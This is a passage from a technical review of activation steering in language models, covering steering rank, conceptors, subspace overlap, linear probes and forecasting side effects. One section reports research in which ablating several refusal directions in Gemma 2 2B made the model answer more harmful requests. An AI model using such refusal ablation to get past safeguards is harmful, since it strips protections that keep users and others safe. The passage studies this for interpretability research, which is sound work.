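| Add k directions at strengths that depend on the input | $\alpha_1(h)\,v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k(h)\,v_k$ | Yes, different inputs can move in different directions |
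| Move towards a random point s in a k-dimensional subspace | $\alpha(s - h)$ | Only across samples |
| Ablate or rescale k directions | Depends on the coordinates $U^\top h$ | Yes |

In the third row, the edited activation is (1 − α)h + αs = (1 − α)(h + αs/(1 − α)), which is the original activation plus a multiple of s, rescaled by 1 − α. Each output therefore comes from steering with one vector, and the rank describes how much that vector varies between outputs.

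### Sampling from a concept

*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sampling to compare ways of representing concepts with many values. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years, and steers four models. Its activations come from sentences that stop just before a concept word, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is".

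Most of their methods turn these activations into an affine subspace, with an offset b and k perpendicular directions in the columns of a matrix L. The benchmark then works as follows:

1. Draw k random numbers z from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and compute the point s = b + Lz.
2. Move the model's activations towards s while it answers an unrelated question, with less force at each new token.
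3. Repeat with 30 points for each of five questions, which gives 150 answers.

Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's values (lion, eagle) and categories (mammals, birds). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four,

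$$\frac{4}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i + 1/d},$$

so one low score pulls the total down sharply.

The table includes two single-direction methods. One uses a difference of means, and the other, ReFT-r1, trains a direction on answers with and without the concept. The pairwise method takes the difference between the means of each pair of values and keeps the k leading directions of these differences. The Gaussian mixture models activations from general text with 9,000 low-dimensional Gaussians, each with its own centre and k directions, and uses the one that best matches the concept. The isotropic baseline adds random noise in every dimension to the concept's mean activation, without learning any directions.

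| Method | Concept, Gemma-3-1B | Diversity, Gemma-3-1B | Overall, Gemma-3-1B | Overall, Gemma-3-27B | Overall, Llama-3.1-8B | Overall, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise differences, affine | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Principal components, affine | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
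| Gaussian mixture | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Isotropic baseline | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

On Gemma-3-1B, five affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59, well above both single-direction methods. Appapogu and colleagues infer that a single direction poorly captures concepts with many values. Simply asking the model for the concept worked best in the three larger models.

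### Rank or offset?

The affine subspaces differ from the single directions in offset as well as rank. The affine methods centre their samples on the concept's mean activation, while the single directions have zero offset.

Suppose a hypothetical model has two numbers per activation and writes about animals when the first is between 9 and 11 and the second is between −2 and 2. Samples from an affine line with offset (10, 0), taken along the second axis with a standard deviation of 1, land in this region 95 percent of the time. A two-dimensional subspace with no offset contains the whole region, but samples from it with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction land there less than 1 percent of the time. The two-dimensional subspace does far worse despite its higher rank because its samples have the wrong centre.

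Scores on the benchmark barely changed when Appapogu and colleagues varied the rank of the affine subspaces from 1 to 16, though some concepts gained slightly. Scores fell in all four models when they set the offset to zero. On Gemma-3-1B, the isotropic baseline, which uses only an offset and noise, beat both single directions.

The component scores are also evidence against rank as the explanation. Extra dimensions should mainly increase diversity, by reaching more of the concept's values, but the difference of means scored 1.42 for diversity, close to the pairwise subspace's 1.53. It fell behind because only some of its answers mentioned the concept. On Gemma-3-27B, it produced slightly more animals that were absent from the training data than the pairwise subspace (43 against 35).

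Part of this shortfall comes from the sampling. With an offset of zero, about half of the random multiples of a direction are negative and push the model away from the concept. If those answers all scored zero for the concept, the other half would average 1.26, double the 0.63 average for all answers. Using 1.26 as the concept score would raise the overall score to about 1.35 if the other components stayed the same, which is still below the affine methods.

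This argument is weaker for the other three models, where the isotropic baseline scored only 0.31 to 0.63, much less than the affine methods, so a good centre was not enough. In Llama and Qwen its fluency also fell to 0.64 and 0.27 out of 2. Noise in every dimension may have broken the text, in which case the baseline is weak evidence about whether the learned directions matter. A fairer test, which the benchmark doesn't include, would sample from a random subspace of the same rank through the same centre. If that worked as well as the learned subspace, the learned directions would be unimportant.

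It includes a set of unrelated nouns, such as "tree", "king" and "door", which shouldn't share a low-dimensional structure. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama, these scored poorly and improved as rank increased, as expected. In Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns, so a subspace's score in that model is weak evidence about the concept's geometry.

For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the seven mean activations and sampled points along it. The curve scored higher than the best affine subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84) but lower in Llama (1.71 against 1.81).

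### Searching for a better single vector

The benchmark tested steering at one fixed layer in each model, chosen partly because sparse autoencoders were available there. A direction that fails at one layer may work at another. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent failures of single directions come from not searching for the right layer and strength.

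The researchers studied 20 styles of response, including humorous, sycophantic and obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models. For each style, they compared responses to 100 questions under five pairs of opposing instructions. This gave 500 difference vectors per layer, which they averaged to get the steering vector. They then ran an optimiser for 50 trials to find the combination of layer and strength with the highest utility. Utility was the average of two scores out of 100 from a judge model, one for expressing the concept and one for coherence.

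The best layer for steering Gemma-3-27B ranged from 28 to 49 depending on the concept, so any single fixed layer would have worked less well than the best one for some of these 20 concepts. *MaxBench* steered the same model at layer 53, but it used different concepts, so that layer may still have been a good choice for them.

Robertson and colleagues also shortened the search by restricting it to the 15 layers where the 500 difference vectors agreed most at the last token of the prompt, as measured by the average cosine between pairs. This cut the number of attempts needed to reach 95 percent of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2, but it noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

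The figures for Gemma-3-27B support the claim that one vector is often enough. The best vector scored higher than the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts, and within two points of it for another eight. It trailed by about six points for "evil" and four for "Golden Gate". This comparison somewhat favours steering, because the optimiser chose the layer and strength using the same questions that produced the final score.

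The search was less successful in the other two models. A coherent answer with no trace of the concept gets a utility of about 50, since it scores 100 on one measure and 0 on the other. Even after a search over layers and strengths, the best vector for "evil" reached only 59.9 in Llama-3.3-70B and 55.3 in Gemma-2-2B, which is not much better than no steering. These results don't show whether a subspace would have worked better.

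### When the direction depends on the question

Robertson and colleagues explain the difficult cases with a measure they call concept granularity. It asks whether the concept's direction stays the same from question to question. Let A be the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors, and γ the average between pairs that come from the same question. Then

$$\text{granularity} = \frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

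Suppose half the questions give the direction (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), with perfect agreement within each question. Then γ is 1, A is about 1/2, and the granularity is 2. The average vector points along (1, 1) and fits neither kind of question well, since its cosine with either direction is 0.71.

Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, higher granularity went with lower utility at the best setting found, with a correlation of −0.46. This is labelled a Pearson correlation in one place in the paper and a Spearman correlation in another. The negative correlation also appears within each model, so it isn't just a result of pooling the three. The published figures for each concept give rank correlations of −0.38 in Gemma-3-27B, −0.45 in Llama and −0.51 in Gemma-2-2B. These correlations are moderate, so granularity leaves most of the differences in utility between concepts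 unexplained.

Granularity also had a narrow observed range, from 0.73 to 1.30. Values below 1 are possible because two vectors that share an instruction can be more similar than two that share a question. If all the vectors for each question point in the same direction, their mean cosine with the average vector is 1/√granularity. This is 0.88 at a granularity of 1.30, so under this simplification averaging would lose little even for the most variable concept. In practice, vectors for the same question differ across instructions, so the average vector fits them less well than this.

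The paper concedes that some concepts vary too much for one vector to represent. Differences between questions accounted for 42 percent of the variation in direction, differences between instructions for 16 percent, and combinations of the two for the remaining 42 percent. Reweighting the instructions hardly changed the steering vector. For the variation between questions, the paper concludes that "a single vector cannot represent a subspace".

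They also tried steering along the direction in which the questions differed most. Utility fell by 18.8 points on average over eight concepts, because this direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept's average vector. But this was again a fixed vector. They didn't test an edit that changes with the question, such as adding (1, 0) for one kind of question and (0, 1) for the other, which their explanation implies is needed.

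### Gates instead of vectors

Conceptors are one kind of edit that does change with the input. Herbert Jaeger introduced them for recurrent neural networks. A conceptor keeps the directions along which a set of activations is large or varies a lot, and shrinks the others:

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}.$$

R is the average of $hh^\top$ over the activations, and a is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor C multiplies the part of an activation h along each eigenvector of R by λ/(λ + 1/a²), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. This factor lies between 0 and 1, whereas a projection multiplies by exactly 0 or 1. To steer, researchers replace h with (1 − β)h + βCh, where β sets the strength.

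The sum of the multipliers is a kind of soft rank, but it depends on the aperture. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the multipliers are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 at a = 1, and the soft rank is 1.5. At a = 10, it is 2.5. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, measured soft ranks of 196 to 198 for sentiment, political leaning and depression in two Gemma models, using 200 sentences per concept. R can't have a higher rank than the number of sentences, so these values reflect the size of the dataset more than the concepts.

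The same paper finds that a conceptor's ten leading directions often contain most of the difference-of-means vector, and infers that a conceptor can do anything that adding a vector can. This doesn't follow, because a conceptor can only rescale what an activation already contains. Suppose the activation is h = (0, 1) and the conceptor C keeps only the first coordinate. Adding the vector (1, 0) to h gives (1, 1), but applying C to h gives (0, 0).

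### Success and failure in robots

The largest reported advantage for conceptors comes from robot control. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. For each task, they recorded 15 attempts and built a conceptor that keeps the directions that are prominent in successful attempts but not in failed ones. They compared this with steering by adding the difference between the mean activations of successes and failures. The table shows average success rates for one model, π0.5, on three sets of simulated tasks.

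| Tasks | No steering | Mean difference added | Conceptor, successes only | Conceptor, successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The mean difference recovered 40 percent of the full conceptor's gain on MetaWorld and about an eighth on the other two. Miao and colleagues conclude that the information separating success from failure is low-rank but not rank-one.

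These gains are good evidence that the conceptor works better on these tasks, but they don't show that its higher rank is the reason. The mean difference adds a vector while the conceptor rescales the activation, so the two methods differ in type of edit as well as rank. The conceptor's advantage on MetaWorld also depends on how it uses the failures. Without them, it still used many dimensions but scored 0.81, about the same as the mean difference.

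"Low-rank" also means that, after the contrast with failures, the conceptor keeps only roughly 1 percent of the model's 1,024 dimensions, or about ten. At β = 0.5, it would halve the activation's components along nearly all the others. Some of the benefit could come from this shrinking alone. A conceptor with the same multipliers but random directions would test that, and one limited to its strongest direction would test whether rank matters. The main comparison includes neither of these controls.

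The comparison between the conceptor and the added vector also does not control for how each method treats the mean. Miao and colleagues subtract the mean before fitting the conceptor but apply the conceptor to the full activation, so it also shrinks parts of the mean. The added vector shifts the mean and changes nothing else. The conceptor also has an extra setting to tune, its aperture.

### Tuning and strength in language models

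Unequal tuning is easier to measure in the language experiments. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scored each method by its win ratio, which is how often a classifier rated the steered answer higher on the concept than the unsteered one. In Gemma-2-2B, conceptors reached 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for two methods that add a vector. At each layer, the researchers reported the best of 63 settings for conceptors and the best of four for added vectors, and they chose those settings on the same 50 prompts they used for the reported scores.

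If no setting had any effect and the results were independent, the best of 63 settings would average about 0.66 by chance, and the best of four about 0.57. Results from real settings are correlated, so the bias from picking the best one is probably smaller, and it can't explain a ratio of 0.82. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor still had an advantage for sentiment, at 0.68 against 0.56. Its advantage shrank to 0.53 against 0.50 for political leaning, and to 0.54 against 0.50 for depression.

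The edits also differed in strength. The paper reports that conceptors produced degenerate text in 13 percent of settings, compared with 30 and 58 percent for the two added vectors. The conceptor result is for the formula with β between 0 and 1, which can never make an activation longer, while the added vectors had strengths of up to 5. In the method with the 58 percent rate, the vector was the mean activation itself, so the highest strength could make an activation several times its normal length. A second version of the conceptor edit, which replaces h with βCh and allows β up to 10, produced degenerate text in 38 percent of settings. The difference in stability may therefore depend more on the size of the edit than on its rank.

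The choice of vector also disadvantaged addition. The researchers wanted to strengthen sentiment of either kind, so they averaged positive and negative sentences together and subtracted the mean of neutral ones. In an appendix, they tested the usual difference between positive and negative means, in both directions.

| Edit | Win ratio, positive prompts | Win ratio, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
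| Add the vector from negative to positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Add the vector from positive to negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Overall, the conceptor scored 0.62, more than either vector. But if each vector were used only on the prompts it suits, the average would be 0.68. Both vectors lie on the same line, so this edit has rank one, and only its sign depends on the prompt. A single direction would therefore have beaten the conceptor on this test if someone had supplied the sentiment of each prompt, which the conceptor doesn't require.

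## Entanglement measured at different ranks

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also compared the sentiment, political leaning and depression subspaces. They reported low overlap and described sentiment and political leaning as nearly orthogonal. Whether that description is right depends on how many directions they compared and how much two unrelated subspaces would overlap.

Researchers call two concepts entangled for at least three reasons: their subspaces share directions, one subspace carries information about the other concept, or editing one concept changes the other. Suppose a network stores a text's language along one axis and its formality along a perpendicular axis, so the two subspaces share no direction. If every French text in a dataset is formal and every English text is informal, a probe can still predict formality from the position on the language axis. And if a later layer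 produces a more formal greeting whenever the text is French, changing that position changes the formality of the output, even if language and formality are uncorrelated in the data.

### Angles between subspaces

For two single directions, the usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of their unit vectors. Two subspaces of rank k have k principal angles instead. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues average the squared cosines:

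$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{k} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $A^\top B$. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Like any angle, it depends on the coordinate system used for the activations.

The measured entanglement between two concepts also depends on k, the number of directions kept for each concept. Suppose a researcher orders each concept's directions by the variance they explain and keeps the first k. One pair of concepts has only their first directions in common, and another pair has only their second directions in common, with all other directions perpendicular. At k = 1, only the first pair overlaps, but at k = 2, both pairs share one direction.

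| k | Only the second directions coincide | Only the leading directions coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At rank one, the first pair of concepts looks unrelated and the second pair looks identical. From rank two onwards, both pairs have the same overlap because the subspaces in each pair share exactly one direction. A researcher who raised the rank from one to two would conclude that the first pair is more entangled than it seemed, and one who raised it from one to ten would conclude that the second pair is hardly entangled.

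How entangled two concepts appear also depends on the summary statistic. At rank ten, the smallest principal angle is zero for both pairs, which looks like complete overlap, but the mean squared overlap is only 0.1.

### What chance would produce

Random subspaces also overlap, and more so at higher ranks. To see how much, rotate the coordinates so that the first k axes span A. The d squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, 1/d. On average, then, a share k/d of the vector's squared length lies inside A. Each column of a random B is such a vector, so the expected overlap is

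$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{k}\right] = \frac{1}{k}\cdot k\cdot\frac{k}{d} = \frac kd.$$

With 768 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance between two subspaces of equal rank is 0.013 at rank 10, 0.13 at rank 100 and 0.5 at rank 384. An overlap of 0.10 is nearly eight times chance at rank 10 but below chance at rank 100. When the rank k equals the full dimension d, every concept overlaps completely with every other. If two subspaces have different ranks, the share of the first expected to lie inside the second is the second's rank divided by d. This baseline applies to the video model's overlap between motion direction and physical plausibility.

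One correction is to divide by the value expected by chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does this for the share of a model's loss gradient that lies in a concept subspace, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A score of 0 means chance, and each additional unit means the share doubles. The maximum score still depends on rank. Because no share can exceed 1, the maximum with 768 dimensions is 6.3 at rank 10 and 1 at rank 384. The formula (overlap − k/d)/(1 − k/d) gives 0 for chance and 1 for identical subspaces at every rank. Neither correction removes the reversals in the table, which come from real differences between the first directions and the later ones.

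The chance level also depends on how the cosines are summarized. Feucht and colleagues average them without squaring. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space have an average cosine of about 0.05 and an average squared cosine of 0.004. Feucht and colleagues compared their results with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same rank, and found that the subspaces for the answers in different tasks overlap far more than expected by chance around layers 16 to 20.

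*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measures entanglement by the smallest principal angle between two subspaces, also in 4,096 dimensions. For random subspaces this angle is typically about 85 degrees at rank 9 and 72 degrees at rank 100, so a fixed cut-off of 80 degrees would mark most unrelated pairs as entangled at rank 100. The paper instead draws 1,000 random pairs with the same ranks as each real pair and uses the fifth percentile of their angles as the cut-off.

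### Sentiment, political leaning and depression

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the ten leading directions of each concept. The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. The activations of their three models have between 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance at rank ten is 0.003 to 0.005. The lowest measured overlap is roughly 40 to 70 times chance and the highest roughly 70 to 120 times, so the subspaces are clearly related, though far from identical.

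This doesn't mean the concepts themselves are related, because the activations were apparently not centred. The paper computes each subspace from the raw activation matrix and doesn't mention subtracting the mean. For example, suppose the activations for one concept vary around (10, 0, 0) along the second axis, and those for another vary around the same point along the third axis, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without centring, the leading direction of both is close to (1, 0, 0), so their overlap at rank one is almost 1, whereas with centring it is 0.

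The sentences for all three concepts are ordinary English, so their average activations are probably similar. If each ten-dimensional subspace contains the same mean direction, that direction alone adds 0.10 to every overlap. An overlap of 0.19 means the ten squared cosines add up to 1.9. Removing the shared direction, whose squared cosine is 1, leaves 0.9 across the other nine, an average of 0.10. The same subtraction lowers 0.34 to 0.27. These remainders are still far above chance, but sentences also have features such as length and punctuation in common, which can create more shared directions. The researchers already had a set of random sentences for another purpose, and its overlap with each concept would be a better baseline than k/d.

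In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured the overlap between concept subspaces in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator. They centred the data and compared seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, each represented by 30 words or phrases. Averaged over ranks 4 to 12, the overlap was 0.028 between unsafe categories, 0.021 between unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The unsafe categories overlap more than random subspaces, but only slightly more than unrelated harmless categories.

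The same study shows that sampling noise lowers the highest overlap one can expect to measure. When the researchers estimated a single unsafe category twice from separate lists of terms, the two subspaces overlapped by only 0.34 with five terms per list and 0.56 with ten. An overlap of 0.34 between two different concepts could therefore be near the maximum for a small sample.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used their overlaps to predict the effect of removing a concept with a conceptor. They state that removing sentiment preserves at least 80 percent of the structure of the other two concepts. By their own measure, projecting out the ten sentiment directions would leave 81 percent of the political subspace but 66 percent of the depression subspace. The conceptor also removes more than those ten directions. At the aperture where the sentiment conceptor has a soft rank of about 196, its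 negation suppresses nearly everything that the 200 training sentences span, so the relevant overlap is the one at rank 196.

Park, Lee and Shim varied the rank they removed. Raising it disturbed harmless concepts such as combat sports and medical emergencies, which lie near unsafe ones, and then began to affect unrelated concepts. They argue that covering unsafe content requires many directions, because its effective rank, a measure of how evenly variance spreads over directions, is about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. But these values largely reflect the lengths of the word lists, since the 30 centred terms for one category can span at most 29 dimensions and the 210 terms for all seven can span at most 209.

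### Information inside and outside a subspace

Angles don't show whether a probe could read one concept from another concept's subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, test this with linear probes for two concepts. They split each activation into the part inside the first concept's subspace and the part outside it, and compute four scores:

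- Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the first concept on the part inside.
- Leakage is the accuracy of a probe for the first concept on the part outside.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe for the second concept on the part inside.
- Interference is the error rate of a probe for the second concept on the part outside.

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept. High purity and low interference mean that the subspace is disentangled from the second concept. Guerner and colleagues use "containment" for something closer to purity. Despite its name, interference here measures what a probe can still decode after an edit, not how the model behaves.

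The BERT biographies cover 28 professions, and the table shows the scores for gender and profession when the profession subspace has 27 or 28 dimensions. Probes on the full activation predict profession with 74.7 percent accuracy and gender with 99.1 percent accuracy. Always guessing the most common label gives 30.0 percent accuracy for profession and 53.5 percent for gender.

| Profession subspace | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity: gender error inside (%) | Interference: gender error outside (%) |
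|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Feature-label covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Removing the profession subspace found by logistic regression does not hurt gender prediction, so the two concepts look disentangled, but most of the information about profession remains. LEACE reduces profession prediction to chance and raises gender errors from 0.9 to 15.1 percent, which makes the concepts look entangled. The correlation between gender and profession in the data probably explains part of this rise. If most nurses in a dataset are women and most surgeons are men, equalizing the average activations of nurses and surgeons also removes some of the difference between women and men.

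The covariance method and LEACE give different purity scores even though they remove the same subspace, the span of the feature-label covariance. They differ only in the projection, which is perpendicular for the covariance method and oblique for LEACE. A probe can predict gender almost perfectly from the perpendicular projection but misclassifies 26.6 percent of cases from the LEACE projection. A purity score therefore depends on both the subspace and the projection onto it.

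The random row also changes how to interpret the purity scores. Gender is so easy to read in BERT that 28 random directions predict it with 95 percent accuracy. The purity of LEACE's profession subspace is well below the maximum, but the subspace contains less linearly readable information about gender than a random subspace of about the same size.

The entanglement almost disappears when measured in the other direction, from gender to profession. Removing LEACE's one-dimensional gender subspace raises the profession error rate only from 25.3 to 26.5 percent, and a profession probe on that subspace does no better than guessing the most common profession. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the difference in dimensions. A single direction can hold little information about 28 professions, and removing it leaves 767 others that a probe can use to predict them.

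### Speakers and phones at rising rank

Naowarat and colleagues also studied how HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional activations, represents the speaker's identity and the phone, the speech sound being spoken. Earlier studies had found that these two concepts occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces from 40 speakers and trained probes on 40 different speakers. A probe on LEACE's speaker subspace got 88.3 percent of phones wrong, compared with 42.3 percent on a random subspace, which is good evidence that the concepts are separate. The earlier studies had instead used the leading components of the speakers' average activations. A probe on those components got 38.7 percent of phones wrong, so that subspace carried slightly more information about phones than a random one.

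The speaker subspace also did not contain all the speaker information, since a probe could still identify 54.4 percent of speakers after LEACE removed the subspace. The researchers therefore estimated a new subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its rank.

| Rank | Speaker accuracy inside (%) | Speaker accuracy outside (%) | Phone error inside (%) | Phone error outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
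| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

At rank 40, speakers and phones are almost completely disentangled, but much of the speaker information lies outside the subspace. At rank 500, the subspace contains nearly all the speaker information, but a probe can also identify about 70 percent of phones from it. Removing those 500 dimensions raises the phone error rate by only five percentage points, because the remaining 268 still carry most of what a probe needs to recognise phones. At the same rank and with the same estimator, a researcher could therefore call the concepts entangled based on purity or disentangled based on interference.

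The last row follows from the definitions, since no dimensions are left outside the subspace. Some of the decline in purity before that point must also come from the subspace's size alone. The sweep has no random subspaces at the higher ranks, so it can't separate the effect of adding speaker directions from that of adding any directions.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Probes on a single layer can't show how an edit affects later layers. If directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v from an activation h leaves r · h unchanged at that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this holds through the rest of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the other direction and the activations at the last token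 of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

Ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, because a later layer can copy information from the first to the second. Suppose a layer adds the first number of an activation to the second, so that (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). Ablating the first axis before this layer gives (0, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the second number ends up at 0 instead of 1. Ablating the second axis leaves the first number at 1, so the effect is not symmetric.

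This is why Wollschläger and colleagues ran their second search for refusal directions, under a condition they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l under study,

$$\cos(h^{(l)},\lambda) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h^{(l)},\mu) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big),$$

where $h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when μ has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. To find such directions, they added a penalty on the squared changes in these cosines to the training objective.

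Because the test uses cosines, perpendicular directions can fail it without interacting. Ablating one direction shortens the activation, which raises the activation's cosine with the other direction even if no later layer reacts. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the second axis, but ablating the first axis turns it into (0, 4), which has a cosine of 1. The effect is small when each direction accounts for only a little of the activation's length, and it can't explain the original finding, in which the cosines fell.

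The best evidence that the condition picks out separate mechanisms comes from ablating several directions together. Gemma 2 2B answered steadily more harmful requests as more of the independent directions were ablated, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers brought no such gain. The independent directions all control refusal, however, so their effects on behaviour are not independent.

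### Predicting side effects

A steering vector meant to change one behaviour may change others, so it is useful to know whether geometry can predict those changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters along difference-of-means directions for about 50 behaviours each. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

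Cosine similarity between the directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in these effects, and the best of five variants explained 23 percent. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Part of the reason is that the side effects between two concepts can depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity, principal angles and, at equal rank, mean squared overlap are the same in both directions, so none of them can predict both effects correctly for these pairs. But this can't be the whole explanation, since most pairs with effects both ways had matching signs and cosine still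 predicted the effects poorly.

Ong and colleagues do better with a measure that treats the two behaviours differently. They use ordinary, unsteered text to fit a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones, and to train a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ is

$$r_j \cdot W v_i.$$

In the copying example, W sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The formula therefore predicts that the first axis has an effect of 1 on the second and the second has an effect of 0 on the first, whereas the cosine is 0 in both directions.

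The method correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78 percent of the side effects in the top tenth by predicted size, whereas always guessing the more common sign was right for 50 to 58 percent. The method was less useful for predicting size, and how easily a behaviour is disturbed in general was a better predictor of which effects would be largest.

A symmetric measure can work better within a narrow set of concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate stories for six emotions and six genres, and used the ratings to place the concepts on a low-dimensional map. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and distance on the map correlated with the size of such effects (0.65 for emotions, 0.42 for genres). The p-value for genres, 0.01, fits 36 pairs better than 30. Using 36 would mean including each concept's effect on itself,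 where the distance is zero and the effect is usually large, and this would inflate the correlation.

A single common factor can also make many behaviours look entangled, much as a shared mean does for subspaces. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, one pattern explained about 64 percent of the variance in side effects. This pattern ran from terse answers to elaborate ones, so that, for example, steering towards initiative also produced longer explanations. About half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed it.

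## Methods for choosing the rank

Most rules for choosing k start from a spectrum, which lists the variance of the activations along each principal component from largest to smallest. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Suppose activations with seven dimensions have the spectrum

$$10,\ 4,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,$$

which adds up to 20. The table applies six rules to it, then applies them again after adding 100 very weak directions with a variance of 0.05 each.

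| Rule | Original spectrum | With 100 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest k that covers 90 percent of the variance | 5 | 57 |
| Elbow at the largest ratio between neighbours | 1 | 7 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Effective rank | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Number of variances above a noise floor of 1 | 3 | 3 |

### Thresholds, elbows and averages

A variance threshold measures compression. At 90 percent, it gives the number of components needed to retain 90 percent of the activations' variance. The choice of 90 percent is a convention, and here 80 percent would give 3 components and 95 percent would give 6. Weak directions can also dominate the count, as the jump from 5 to 57 shows. The 90 percent rule keeps only two of the four directions tied at variance 1, and nothing in the data determines which two, so researchers with identical data could get different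 five-dimensional subspaces.

An elbow is the point where a plot of the spectrum stops falling steeply. Here the largest ratio between neighbouring values, 10 to 4, puts the elbow after the first component, but the curve flattens only after the third. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (Chandak and Yun, 2026) shows a spectrum with no clear elbow, from simulated data with 15 real signals, 1,000 dimensions and 100 samples.

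The participation ratio and the entropy-based effective rank measure how evenly the variance is spread:

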